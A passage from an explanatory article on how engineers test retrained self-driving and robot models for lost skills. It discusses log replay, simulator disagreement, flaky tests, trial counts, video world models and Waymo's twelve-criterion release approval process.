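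Waymo's team therefore also compared releases with each other, and found that the candidate had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in one group of scenarios with a pedestrian crossing ahead. The older release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The candidate braked earlier and harder, but more of its runs ended in contact. The team judged the new behavior more conservative and changed nothing, since the release still met the standard. That may have been right, but the team accepted more simulated collisions because it had a good explanation for them. The earlier braking also changed when the reference driver started to react, so the benchmark differed slightly between the two releases.

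### Why log replay breaks

The easiest way to test a model on old recordings is to feed it the recorded images and compare its output with what the driver did. The model controls nothing, so every image comes from the recorded path, and small errors never accumulate.

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) tested two public steering models in 50 simulated scenarios, first on a fixed sequence of images and then with the model steering. The two methods disagreed in 22 scenarios for one model and 17 for the other, and the fixed images gave the more favorable result each time. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree on every image, but the car drifted more than 1.5 meters from the center of its lane when the model steered. These simple models only steered, so their disagreement rates are weak evidence about a current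 robotaxi, but accumulating errors are a problem for any system whose actions determine what it encounters next.

In log replay, the new release controls a simulated car while all other road users follow their recorded paths. This works as long as the simulated car stays close to where the recorded car was. Suppose the old release waited ten seconds behind a van and the new one waits only four. At 5 meters per second, the simulated car will be up to 30 meters ahead of the recorded one. A cyclist who rode through an empty gap in the recording may now ride into the simulated car, and the simulator counts a collision even though a real cyclist would have stopped.

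Replay can also hide faults. A pedestrian in the recording may have stayed on the curb because the old release was approaching quickly. If the new release slows down, a real pedestrian might step out, but the recorded one stays on the curb, so engineers don't find out how the new release would have responded.

One remedy is to replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react. An oncoming driver can then brake when the robotaxi pulls out. The driver's stopping distance is

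d = vτ + v² / (2a)

where v is speed, τ is reaction time and a is the rate of braking. At 13 meters per second (about 29 miles per hour), a driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in 34 meters. One who takes 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 48 meters. If the robotaxi blocks the lane 40 meters ahead, the same maneuver passes with one simulated driver and ends in a crash with the other.

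Engineers therefore need a good model of human behavior. Waymo (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, described using both a single fixed model of human responses and a model that covers a range of them. It acknowledged a fair amount of uncertainty about how people, particularly pedestrians and cyclists, would react. This uncertainty matters most when retraining has made a release more assertive. If the simulated drivers yield too readily, the car can take smaller gaps without any apparent problem.

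### Simulated deployments

In its 2020 account, Waymo describes simulated deployments that estimate how often a release would crash, fail to finish a trip or break a traffic rule in a particular service area. These are meant to show how the release would behave over weeks of ordinary driving, which a suite of emergency scenarios can't do.

One kind of test runs the new software on large numbers of old driving logs. It takes few enough resources for individual developers to use, but its results depend on how well the simulation represents what would have happened. Another kind has the new software drive on public roads with a trained operator in the car. When the operator takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened without the takeover. This is slower but more credible, because the new software controls the car nearly all the time.

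In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used simulation to count the contacts that operator takeovers had prevented. The work covered 6.1 million miles driven in Arizona in 2019, according to Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations*. Waymo's 2026 fleet drives that distance in about a week and a half.

Simulated deployments can reveal regressions in situations that nobody thought to store as a test, and Kusano and colleagues report using them for this. But rare situations are as rare in these logs as on the road, so a skill needed once every 100,000 miles would come up only about 60 times in 6.1 million miles of logs.

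### Generated worlds

Reactive road users solve only part of the replay problem, because the recorded images still show the street from the old car's position. Engineers can use those images to rebuild the scene in three dimensions. One common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, soft-edged colored blobs. The result looks convincing near the original route, but if the new release swings wider around the van, the simulator has to render surfaces that no camera recorded, and the images become distorted.

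*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a learned simulator that generates the missing views. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments, and it produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can send the simulated car along a different route, rearrange the road and its traffic, or change the weather with a text description. Waymo mentions using it to check whether a car that yielded could safely have gone ahead, which is what engineers would want to know about the van.

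The simulator can also create scenes that a fleet may never have recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. It can turn ordinary dashcam video into the sensor data a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

This could greatly widen the range of a scenario suite, but the model has to guess whatever the cameras didn't record, such as whether someone was standing behind the van. Waymo's announcement includes impressive videos but no measurements of how often a release behaves the same way in a generated scene as on a real street.

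Waymo did check its older simulator this way. Before each launch, it staged about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft mannequins and ran the same software in simulation. It required the simulation to show at least as many collisions as the track did. This rule is cautious, but a simulator that predicted far too many collisions would also satisfy it. The 70 scenarios are also only about half a percent of the suite.

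### Situations and faults outside the suite

Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, Waymo's engineers reviewed 419 events from test drives in which another road user had caused a conflict, the operator had taken over, and simulation predicted a collision without the takeover. The suite had no scenario for 106 of them (25%), even though the engineers had already drawn on crash databases, years of road testing and a systematic list of possible conflicts. Of those 106, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers hadn't anticipated. The engineers added scenarios for the missing events, but this kind of review can find a missing scenario only after a test car has encountered it on the road.

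Engineers can also look for failures close to situations already in the suite. Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched passing simulations for near misses. Their program cut out the few seconds around each near miss and reran them with small changes, such as a different vehicle or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle. This exposed more than twice as many failures as choosing moments at random. The method makes good use of simulations the company has already run, but it can't add kinds of scenarios that the suite lacks, such as those involving trams.

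Even when a test suite includes the right situation, its pass criteria may measure the wrong thing. Waymo's collision count in 2022 left out impacts to the rear of the robotaxi, and the method did not estimate whether another car would hit the robotaxi after it stopped suddenly. Both choices make sense for testing how well a car avoids hitting things, but a release that had learned to brake much too hard could still do well on this count. Engineers would need other tests, such as simulated deployments, to notice the problem.

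When no simple rule can determine whether the car behaved properly, developers ask experts to judge. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) warns that these judgments depend on the experts' experience. For example, two reviewers might disagree about whether a car behaved properly when it waited four seconds behind a van.

### Simulators that disagree

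In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping model on the same 70-meter road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. Across three lane-keeping systems, only 47% of the failures they found with a single simulator also occurred in the others. When they searched with two simulators together, the figure rose to 70%.

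A failure that occurs in several simulators is more likely to come from the driving model, but the simulators could all misrepresent the same thing. The systems tested were much simpler than a robotaxi, and the researchers used the simulators unmodified. A company that has spent years calibrating one simulator to its own cars should do better.

A simulator's level of detail also affects test results. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested two research driving systems, each in a low-fidelity simulator and in a high-fidelity one that takes more compute. The low-fidelity simulators gave the driving system the true positions of objects and used a simple model of how the car moves. The high-fidelity ones added detailed physics and, for one system, simulated lidar. Across 592 scenarios, the low- and high-fidelity simulators gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time for one system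 and 62.3% for the other.

Those figures make the agreement look better than it was, because nearly all of it was on scenarios that the car passed. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. When at least one simulator reported a failure, the other therefore agreed less than one time in ten. (The paper is inconsistent about which kind of simulator reported more of the disputed failures.)

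Results can differ even between runs of the same simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel among the causes. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection* found that between 1% and 5% of its simulated driving tests were flaky, passing on some runs and failing on others.

Even a small share of flaky scenarios can distort a release comparison. Suppose 3% of 10,000 scenarios are flaky and each of those passes half the time. If engineers run each release once, they can expect about 75 false regressions (300 × 0.5 × 0.5) and as many false improvements, even if the two releases are identical. They would have to rerun the apparent regressions to find the real ones.

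Waymo's simulator was more stable. Kusano and colleagues repeated the full evaluation about ten times with the same software, and 95% of the changes in a group's collision score were at most 1.5% of the group's scenarios. An average group had about 370 scenarios, so its score could still move by five or six collisions with no change to the software. The number of scenarios with a different result may have been higher, because failures and improvements cancel out in the score.

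### When the test itself changes

Engineers also update the test harness, the software that prepares the inputs, runs the model and scores the results. An update can change verdicts even if the model stays the same.

*One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) used a method called TetraState to test V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on 506 pairs of clips. One clip in each pair was physically possible, and the other showed something impossible, such as a solid object passing through a barrier. The model passed if the possible clip was easier for it to predict. The researchers ran every pair under four settings that gave the model different amounts of preceding video, and recorded how many of the four verdicts were correct.

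One team found a bug in its own harness, which was averaging meaningless zeros into the scores. Fixing it moved accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%. Anyone watching accuracy alone would have missed that the results of 11 pairs changed, five for the worse and six for the better. For three pairs, the verdict went from correct under all four settings to wrong under all four.

A deliberate change to how the harness used the preceding video had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, but the results of 214 pairs changed, 114 of them for the worse. The higher accuracy was misleading, because the number of pairs with a correct majority verdict fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because more pairs ended in a two-two tie, and ties were left out of the calculation. Comparing majority verdicts pair by pair would also have missed 43 of the regressions, because the number of correct verdicts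 fell without changing the majority.

The researchers tested a video model on short physics clips and chose the two harness changes after seeing their effects, so their numbers can't be used to predict what would happen in a driving suite. But a driving suite has a far more complicated harness, with simulated sensors, simulated road users and grading software. A company that upgrades any of these should rerun the old release on the new harness. If it compares the new release with stored results from the old harness, it can't tell whether the release or the harness caused a difference.

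### When tests leak into training

A failed scenario is very useful training data, but once engineers have trained on it, a pass no longer shows that the model can handle similar events, because it may have learned that particular scene. Engineers also have to put all the variations of an event in either training or testing, because a random split can put near-copies in both. If 200 of 300 variations of one delivery driver jumping from one van go into training, the other 100 are hardly new to the model.

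Learned simulators make it harder to keep test scenarios out of training because companies can use the same simulator for both. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that Waymo uses its generated worlds to train its driving technology on rare situations, and Waymo's own announcement also presents them as a safety benchmark. Waymo could easily keep separate sets for training and testing, so this isn't evidence of leakage, but somebody has to enforce the separation.

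Leakage can also happen without any training on the tests. Suppose engineers train 20 candidate models and release the one with the best score on a suite of 10,000 scenarios. All 20 would pass 98% of a very large set of similar scenarios. By chance, their scores on this suite vary with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 · 0.98 · 0.02) = 14 scenarios

The best of 20 such scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring model therefore appears to have about 174 failures instead of 200, an advantage that would disappear on new scenarios. Retrained models tend to share many failures, which makes the effect smaller in practice. Engineers usually guard against it with a second suite that they don't consult until they have chosen a candidate.

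### Choosing tests when the full suite is too expensive

Running every scenario many times on every candidate can take too much time and computing, particularly during development, when engineers may want to test several changes a day. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (Jiang, Sun and Zheng, 2025) reviews 122 studies of ways to make such testing more efficient. Engineers can run only the tests that a change might affect, run the tests most likely to fail first, or remove redundant tests. Most of the studies dealt with traditional software.

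Jiang and colleagues point out that even a small change to an autonomous system can spread through perception, planning and control. After retraining, engineers usually cannot safely rule out any test, whereas for ordinary code, running only the affected tests works well.

Running a random sample of the test suite is simple but can miss failures in rare skills. Suppose the suite has 10,000 scenarios, five of them involve trams, and the new release fails all five. If engineers run a random tenth of the suite, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the sample will include none of the tram scenarios. It makes more sense to always run the tests for rare, dangerous situations and to sample the ordinary ones.

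Another option is to run most tests in a fast simulator and use a slower one only for doubtful cases. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues trained a small model to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators would give the same verdict, and they used the fast one when it predicted agreement. In the same amount of time, this found about twice as many confirmed failures as using only the slow simulator, with 31% fewer runs of the slow simulator.

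That is a good result for a team searching for new failures, but less reassuring for one deciding whether to release. The researchers sampled tests that had passed in the less compute-intensive simulator and reran them in the more intensive one. In the emergency-braking scenario, 20% failed, and for the other driving system, 16% did. A release team that relied on the first simulator's passes would have missed those failures.

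### Thousands of rare events in a night

A company can use a simulation suite to test a rare skill far more often than its cars will need it on the road. If a situation comes up once in every 100,000 miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would encounter it about 40 times a week, in different places and under different conditions. Engineers can simulate it on demand. One of the research systems in *SimFusion* took about 30 seconds per test in the slow simulator. At that speed, ten computers could run 9,600 tests in an eight-hour night, while the fleet would need more than four years to encounter the situation that many times.

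Engineers can also test both releases in exactly the same situations, which never happens on the road. Kusano and colleagues kept a fixed set of scenarios partly because releases are difficult to compare when the scenarios change with each one. They could also change only one condition, and they repeated the entire San Francisco and Phoenix evaluation in simulated light fog. Waymo allowed several weeks for a full evaluation of a candidate, but its developers could also run the tests on individual software changes long before a release candidate existed.

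## Testing retrained models for robot arms and humanoids

A driving simulator needs little simulation of touch because a car mostly has to avoid other objects, while a robot arm has to handle them. Whether the arm picks up a mug can depend on a few millimeters in a finger's position, how slippery the glaze is, and whether the mug turns as the fingers close. Cloth and liquids are even harder to simulate because they change shape as the robot handles them.

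Suppose a company retrains the model in its household robots to fold towels better. Its engineers need to check that the robots can still hang mugs on a rack, load a dishwasher and do dozens of other tasks. They can test the old and new models many times on each task with a real robot, but somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt, for example by moving the mug from the rack back to the table. 1X, which makes humanoid home robots, estimated in its technical report *1X World Model* (2025) that fully testing one model in varied homes takes days to weeks. One round of training can produce dozens of candidate models. Automatic resets help, but 1X notes that AutoEval, a research system that resets scenes and scores attempts by itself, handles at most about 850 attempts a day, and only in fixed tabletop scenes.

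### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the old model hangs the mug in 45 of 50 trials and the new one in 40 of 50. That looks like a drop from 90% to 80%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if engineers repeated the experiment, is

√(0.9 · 0.1/50 + 0.8 · 0.2/50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 points. The gap of 10 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the usual convention is to want about 2 before ruling out chance. Even if the true success rates are exactly 90% and 80%, an experiment of this size would reach that standard only about 30% of the time.

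To detect a real drop from p₁ to p₂ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, engineers need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials of each model. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the old model succeeds 90% of the time, this gives:

| New model's success rate | Trials needed of each model |
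|---|---|
| 85% | about 680 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 70% | about 60 |
| 50% | about 17 |

These numbers are for a single skill. Testing 30 skills with 200 trials of each model per skill takes 12,000 trials, or two weeks at AutoEval's pace. With 30 separate tests at the 5% level, there is also a 79% chance of at least one false alarm even if the two models are identical. Engineers can hold the overall risk to 5% by dividing that 5% among the skills, but they then need about 400 trials of each model per skill.

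Large losses, like those in robot models trained without replay, take far fewer trials to find than small ones. Suppose engineers run the new model five times on each skill and investigate whenever it succeeds no more than twice. A model that still succeeds 90% of the time will trigger an investigation less than 1% of the time, and one that has dropped to 20% will trigger one 94% of the time. Checking a hundred skills this way takes 500 trials. Engineers could then save the large experiments for skills where a ten-point drop would be dangerous or expensive.

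### Stopping a comparison early

Engineers could also save trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but repeating an ordinary significance test as results come in raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose they plan 50 trials of each model, test at the 5% significance level after every ten, and stop if they find a difference. Two identical models would then appear to differ about 14% of the time, because any of the five tests could give a false alarm.

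A sequential test allows for the repeated checks in advance. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one for robots called STEP. At any point, the experiment's record consists of three numbers: the old model's successes, the new model's successes, and the number of trials of each. Before the experiment starts, a program sorts every possible record into "new model better", "new model worse" or "keep going". To do this, it assumes that the two models are equally good and calculates how likely each record is, for many possible success rates. It then marks as many records as it can as stopping points while keeping

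P(false alarm by trial n) ≤ α · n / N

where α is the total risk the engineers accept and N is the most trials they are willing to run. With α at 5% and N at 500, the risk may reach only 0.2% by trial 20, so only a lopsided result can stop the experiment that early.

In one experiment, Snyder and colleagues compared two versions of a towel-folding model from the same training run. Over 50 trials each, one version succeeded 56% of the time and the other 92%. The sequential test STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each version, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen beforehand. On three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials of each model in total, compared with 1,500 for a fixed plan of 500 per task and at least 554 for earlier sequential methods.

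Small differences in success rate still take many trials to confirm. In 100 trials each, the published robot models Octo and OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, and no statistical test could distinguish them. Snyder and colleagues estimated that confirming a gap of that size would take up to about 500 trials.

When a result is undecided, the models may still differ in quality. A company that approves any model without a statistically significant drop in success rate can therefore make approval easier by running fewer trials. A better rule requires evidence that the new model isn't much worse than the old one. Suppose the old model succeeds 90% of the time, and engineers want to rule out a drop of more than 5 percentage points. If they accept a 5% risk of passing a model that is 5 points worse, and want an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good, they need about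 445 trials of each model.

### Fair trials on real robots

These calculations assume that both models are tested under the same conditions, which takes some care to arrange with physical robots. If operators test the old model in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, a difference in results could come from the light. Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, grouped its trials by starting arrangement. For each arrangement, the robot ran every model once in random order, and the person running the trials didn't know which model was which. Between trials, the operator used an image of the desired scene, laid over the live camera picture, to put everything back in the same place.

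The team compared models trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, some then trained further on a single task, with models trained only on that task. It ran 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones, generally 50 real or 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, model and conditions. It aimed for tasks with success rates near 50%, which leave room for both improvement and decline. At that rate, 50 trials of each model can reliably detect only gaps of about 27 percentage points or more. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

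On average, broad training followed by training on one task worked best. On the simulated task of turning a cup upside down, however, the single-task training made the model much worse, and it succeeded in only 33.5% of trials. In 89 of 200 trials, the robot never moved away from its starting pose. This failure didn't occur when the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions, so a test under only those conditions would have missed it, and the average across tasks would have hidden it.

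Some demonstrations began with the robot standing still. Removing those moments from the training data helped the single-task models in simulation but made the broadly trained model worse, because that model more often started a task nobody had asked for.

After the evaluation, the team discovered that its code had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. It did not repeat all the experiments because physical trials cost too much. Instead, it checked the effect of the error with a smaller set of simulated trials. A company that retrains every few weeks would face the cost of physical trials with every release.

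### Sharing the trials among laboratories

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads physical trials across seven universities that have the same type of robot arm. An evaluator asks a central server for two models, sets up any scene and task, and runs both without knowing which models they are. The evaluator scores each model's progress from 0 to 100, says which one was better, and explains why.

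To turn these preferences into a ranking, the simplest method gives each model a strength θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A model whose strength is one unit higher than another's should then win 73% of their comparisons. Atreya and colleagues also estimated the difficulty of different groups of tasks, because a task that neither model can do is little help in judging which is better.

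RoboArena collected 612 pairwise comparisons among seven models. To get a reference ranking, evaluators also ran the other five models on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The pairwise ranking agreed with the reference better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 44 trials per model on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The reference used the same scenes and tasks as the comparisons, which gave RoboArena some advantage, but the conventional evaluation also covered far fewer situations.

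Evaluators often gave two models the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved more confidently. This makes the method promising for detecting behavior shifts, but it is less suited to finding a lost rare skill. If hanging mugs came up in one comparison out of 200, about three of the 612 comparisons would test it, and a model that lost all three would barely change rank. Evaluators also choose their own tasks, so a particular skill may not come up at all.

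### Physics simulators matched to real scenes

A simulator can return a mug to its starting position instantly. To make the simulator match a real scene, engineers model the objects' shapes, weights and friction, and adjust the simulated arm until it responds to commands like the real one. SIMPLER, a widely used research simulator, also edits its images to look more like those from the real cameras. PolaRiS rebuilds the scene from real images with Gaussian splatting, which driving companies also use, but engineers must repeat this for every scene. *Scalable Policy Evaluation with Video World Models* (2025) argues that even careful modeling often fails to reproduce real physics and images accurately.

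In the Toyota team's results, simulation and real-robot tests agreed on one comparison but not another. The broadly trained models with extra training did best on average in both. Without the extra training, they roughly tied with single-task models in simulation but did worse on real robots under ordinary conditions. The simulated average covered 16 tasks and the real one only three, so the choice of tasks may explain some of the difference.

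All three real tasks also had simulated versions. Every model did better in reality than in simulation on two of them, turning a mug the right way up and putting a kiwi in the center of a table. On the mug task, the simulator's time limit cut off attempts that would have succeeded. The team couldn't explain the difference on the kiwi task.

Simulation made it practical to run 200 trials per task, which is how the team found the robot that wouldn't move. But on the three real tasks, the extra training caused no comparable drop in performance below the single-task models, so it is unclear how well the simulator predicts such failures on a physical robot.

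### Video simulators

Engineers can use a model that generates video as the simulator, which avoids building each scene. The robot's model receives real camera images and chooses its next movements. The simulator then generates the images the cameras would record after those movements, and the process repeats with the new images. At the end, a person or another AI model judges whether the robot succeeded at the task.

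In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras. The team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics model on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked the predictions against physical trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. A company could therefore use it to choose among candidates, but not to verify that a candidate succeeds at least 95% of the time.

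The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects or change the background, then built the same scenes with real props. For the strongest version, predicted and real success across these changes had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The simulator was less accurate at comparing versions on unfamiliar objects, because all the versions did badly with them.

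The team also searched for unsafe behavior, which is more useful for finding rare failures. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on request with scissors still on the keyboard. The team reproduced both failures with real props, so the simulator can find dangerous mistakes that would be hard to test for safely. But confirming selected failures doesn't show how many others the simulator missed. Each simulation lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

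1X's simulator predicts both video and the chance of success for its humanoids. The company's tests mostly compared versions of models that pick up an object and drop it through an opening. A version with a much higher simulated score was likely to do better in reality. 1X (2025) calculates that a simulator with 70% accuracy in judging success can pick the better of two models 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 percentage points.

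That depends on how many situations engineers simulate. If the simulator's mistakes are equally likely in both directions, 70% accuracy shrinks a 15-point gap to

(2 · 0.7 − 1) · 15 = 6 points

and engineers need about 230 simulated attempts with each model to pick the better one 90% of the time. If the mistakes favor one model, running more attempts won't help. 1X found that without examples of real failures in its training data, its simulator was too optimistic. It moved objects into easier positions, for example, or let the robot grasp things beyond its reach.

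1X also proposes storing situations where robots failed in customers' homes and running every new model on them, much as driving companies do with road events. Its example is a robot that fails to brew coffee with an unfamiliar coffee maker. But the simulator also performs poorly on objects missing from its training data. With too little air-fryer data, it showed the robot pulling the whole appliance off the counter along with the tray. A collection of only failures would miss most regressions, so engineers would need to store successes as well.

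### When the ranking is right but the failures are wrong

*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein et al., 2026) trained a video simulator on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table. The simulator also infers which movements would have produced the video it generates, and stops if these differ too much from what the robot's model commanded. Across seven versions of the VLA π0.5, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.929. It was 0.984 on the simulator's training task and 0.870 when the robot had to put trash where the utensils normally went and vice versa.

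These correlations are less impressive than they look. Tseng and colleagues scored each version separately on choosing the right object, lifting it and placing it, then calculated the correlation across all 21 success rates. One version chose correctly 95% of the time but placed objects correctly only 13% of the time, so a simulator could get a fairly high correlation just by predicting that placing is harder than choosing. The versions also differed widely in placement success on the original task, from 1% to 35%, whereas a company's successive releases may differ by a few percentage points. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, from the video company Runway, reports that the company's own robot simulator sometimes reversed the order of models with similar performance.

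Tseng and colleagues checked whether matching trials failed in the same way, and their simulator did better at this than three others. But Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven video simulators in *WorldFailBench* and found serious problems. They used two physics simulators and a G1 humanoid as references and compared why, where and under what conditions robots failed. In one case, the robot dropped a cloth in the reference trial but reached for the wrong object in the generated one. An engineer would fix these two failures differently.

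The video simulators' predicted rates of planning and execution failures differed from those in one of the physics simulators by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the video simulator. Even the video simulator that tracked success rates best was poor at predicting the stage of the task where each model would fail.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that made success drop sharply. The video simulators underestimated the change in success in 95.2% of these tests. This is a serious weakness for regression testing. If retraining leaves a robot able to use a basket in only some of the positions it could handle before, a simulator with this weakness may not show the loss.

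More realistic images might not fix this. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared video simulators and found that consistency over long tasks and accurate responses to the robot's commands mattered more than short-term visual realism for judging robot models.

### Comparing successive versions of one model

Published tests of whether a new robot release has lost old skills are hard to find. Zhu and colleagues retested old tasks on physical arms after further training, but their experiments covered only ten tasks in a laboratory. Other researchers usually compare versions by overall performance. *WorldGym* (2025), for example, reports that a video simulator preserved the ranking of versions and training checkpoints, but a higher-ranked version can still be worse at individual tasks. *WorldFailBench* includes four versions of a G1 model for each of two tasks, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes,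 with 50 real trials per version and task. Zhang and colleagues used them to test the simulators, not to look for skills that a later version had lost.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) compares 2025 and 2026 entries in the BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest on simulated household tasks, and reports the change in score for each of 50 shared tasks. On ten tasks that the researchers reviewed in detail, the rate of complete success rose from 20% to 36%. The newer robot fell less often and no longer got stuck, but failures to pick up or place objects accurately did not decline. The researchers suggest that fewer attempts ended early, so more reached the difficult steps.

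A higher overall success rate can hide a regression in one step of a task. Suppose a robot has to take a jar out of a cabinet and open it. In 100 attempts, the old model gets the jar out 50 times and opens it 40 times. The new one gets it out 90 times and opens it 54 times. Overall success has risen from 40% to 54%, but the robot now opens only 60% of the jars it takes out, down from 80%. Counting failures can also suggest a regression where there is none. If the new model still opened 80% of the jars it took out, it would fail to open 18 instead of 10, because it got more of them out of the cabinet.

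*RoboCoEvo* (2026) reports a similar shift on a task with a jar in a cabinet. As the model got better at taking the jar out, new kinds of failure appeared in later steps. The researchers had built programs to help an earlier version recover from its mistakes, but these did not cover the newer version's mistakes. A company would therefore have to retest its recovery software with each retrained model, even if the software had not changed. Engineers should also start some trials with the jar already on the counter, to test whether the robot can still open it.

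## Who approves a release, and what the law requires

Test results alone rarely settle whether a company should deploy a release. The van release might have fewer simulated collisions overall but slightly more in one group of pedestrian scenarios, and it might also have started stopping in awkward places. In the United States, the company itself decides whether that is good enough, and Waymo has described in some detail how it makes that decision.

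### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to review a candidate release.

| Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm would follow |
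| Verification and validation | Whether the release meets each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Emergencies that other road users cause, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowdowns and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores on traffic-law scenarios and success rates per encounter |
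| Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers still discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Known risks above "very low", and whether teams resolve them on time |
| Field safety | How well the company watches for new problems on the road |

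Predicted collision risk is the only criterion whose published wording includes a comparison with earlier releases. Waymo has to show that this risk is improving from release to release and link the changes to specific engineering work. Reviewers also receive a "hillclimbing report" as background, which compares releases on measures that engineers track frequently, but it is not a formal criterion.

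None of the twelve requires a new release to pass every scenario the old one passed. In collision avoidance testing, Waymo adds up the results within each group of scenarios, so a newly passed scenario can offset a newly failed one. If the van release had lost the ability to handle trams, reviewers would probably discover this from the traffic-law scenarios or the list of severe situations, provided these included trams.

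Waymo sets a target for each criterion before it evaluates the release, but it doesn't publish the targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. They may be right, but outsiders who know what Waymo measures still don't know what counts as a pass.

### From test reports to a decision

Each criterion has an owner, a technical expert who oversees its tests, recommends the target and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which Waymo described in 2020 as executives from its safety, engineering and product teams, makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets in advance, which makes it harder to lower them after the results are known.

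The board weighs the criteria together. According to Favarò and colleagues, no criterion outranks the others and one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked whole deployments in the past. The board can also approve a release with conditions. It can cap the fleet's total mileage, allow fewer miles in a city with less predictable weather, or exclude a new capability such as driving in denser fog. It approves the gradual rollout plan when it approves the release.

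This flexibility makes sense, because narrowly missing the target for awkward stops should count less than a new tendency to hit cyclists. But experts can talk themselves into accepting a regression. Waymo accepted one in a group of pedestrian scenarios in 2022, and outsiders can't tell how often it does so.

To check its own judgment, Waymo has a separate team write the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the approval process keeps risk acceptably low. Another internal reviewer then looks for bias. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has also audited the safety case program by reviewing policy documents and interviewing staff, according to a Waymo statement in CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings* (2025). An audit like this can confirm that Waymo follows its procedures, but not that the procedures would catch a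 lost skill in a particular release.

In 2020 Waymo wrote that any new version of its driving system, including a software upgrade, needed a readiness decision. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes the same analysis for "safety-relevant software updates", so someone also has to decide which updates are relevant to safety. A retrained driving model would almost certainly qualify.

Once a release is on the road, the Field Safety Committee takes over much of the work. Its members come from safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams, and they review concerns from employees, riders, the public and suppliers. Engineers on call around the clock can stop all or part of the fleet. The committee can also order a hotfix, as it did on October 30, 2025, for the school-bus fault. Waymo began installing the new software six days later.

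The Safety Board handles the most serious problems, including recalls. In April 2026 it decided to recall the software that could drive vehicles into floodwater, four days after Waymo had restricted its service, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

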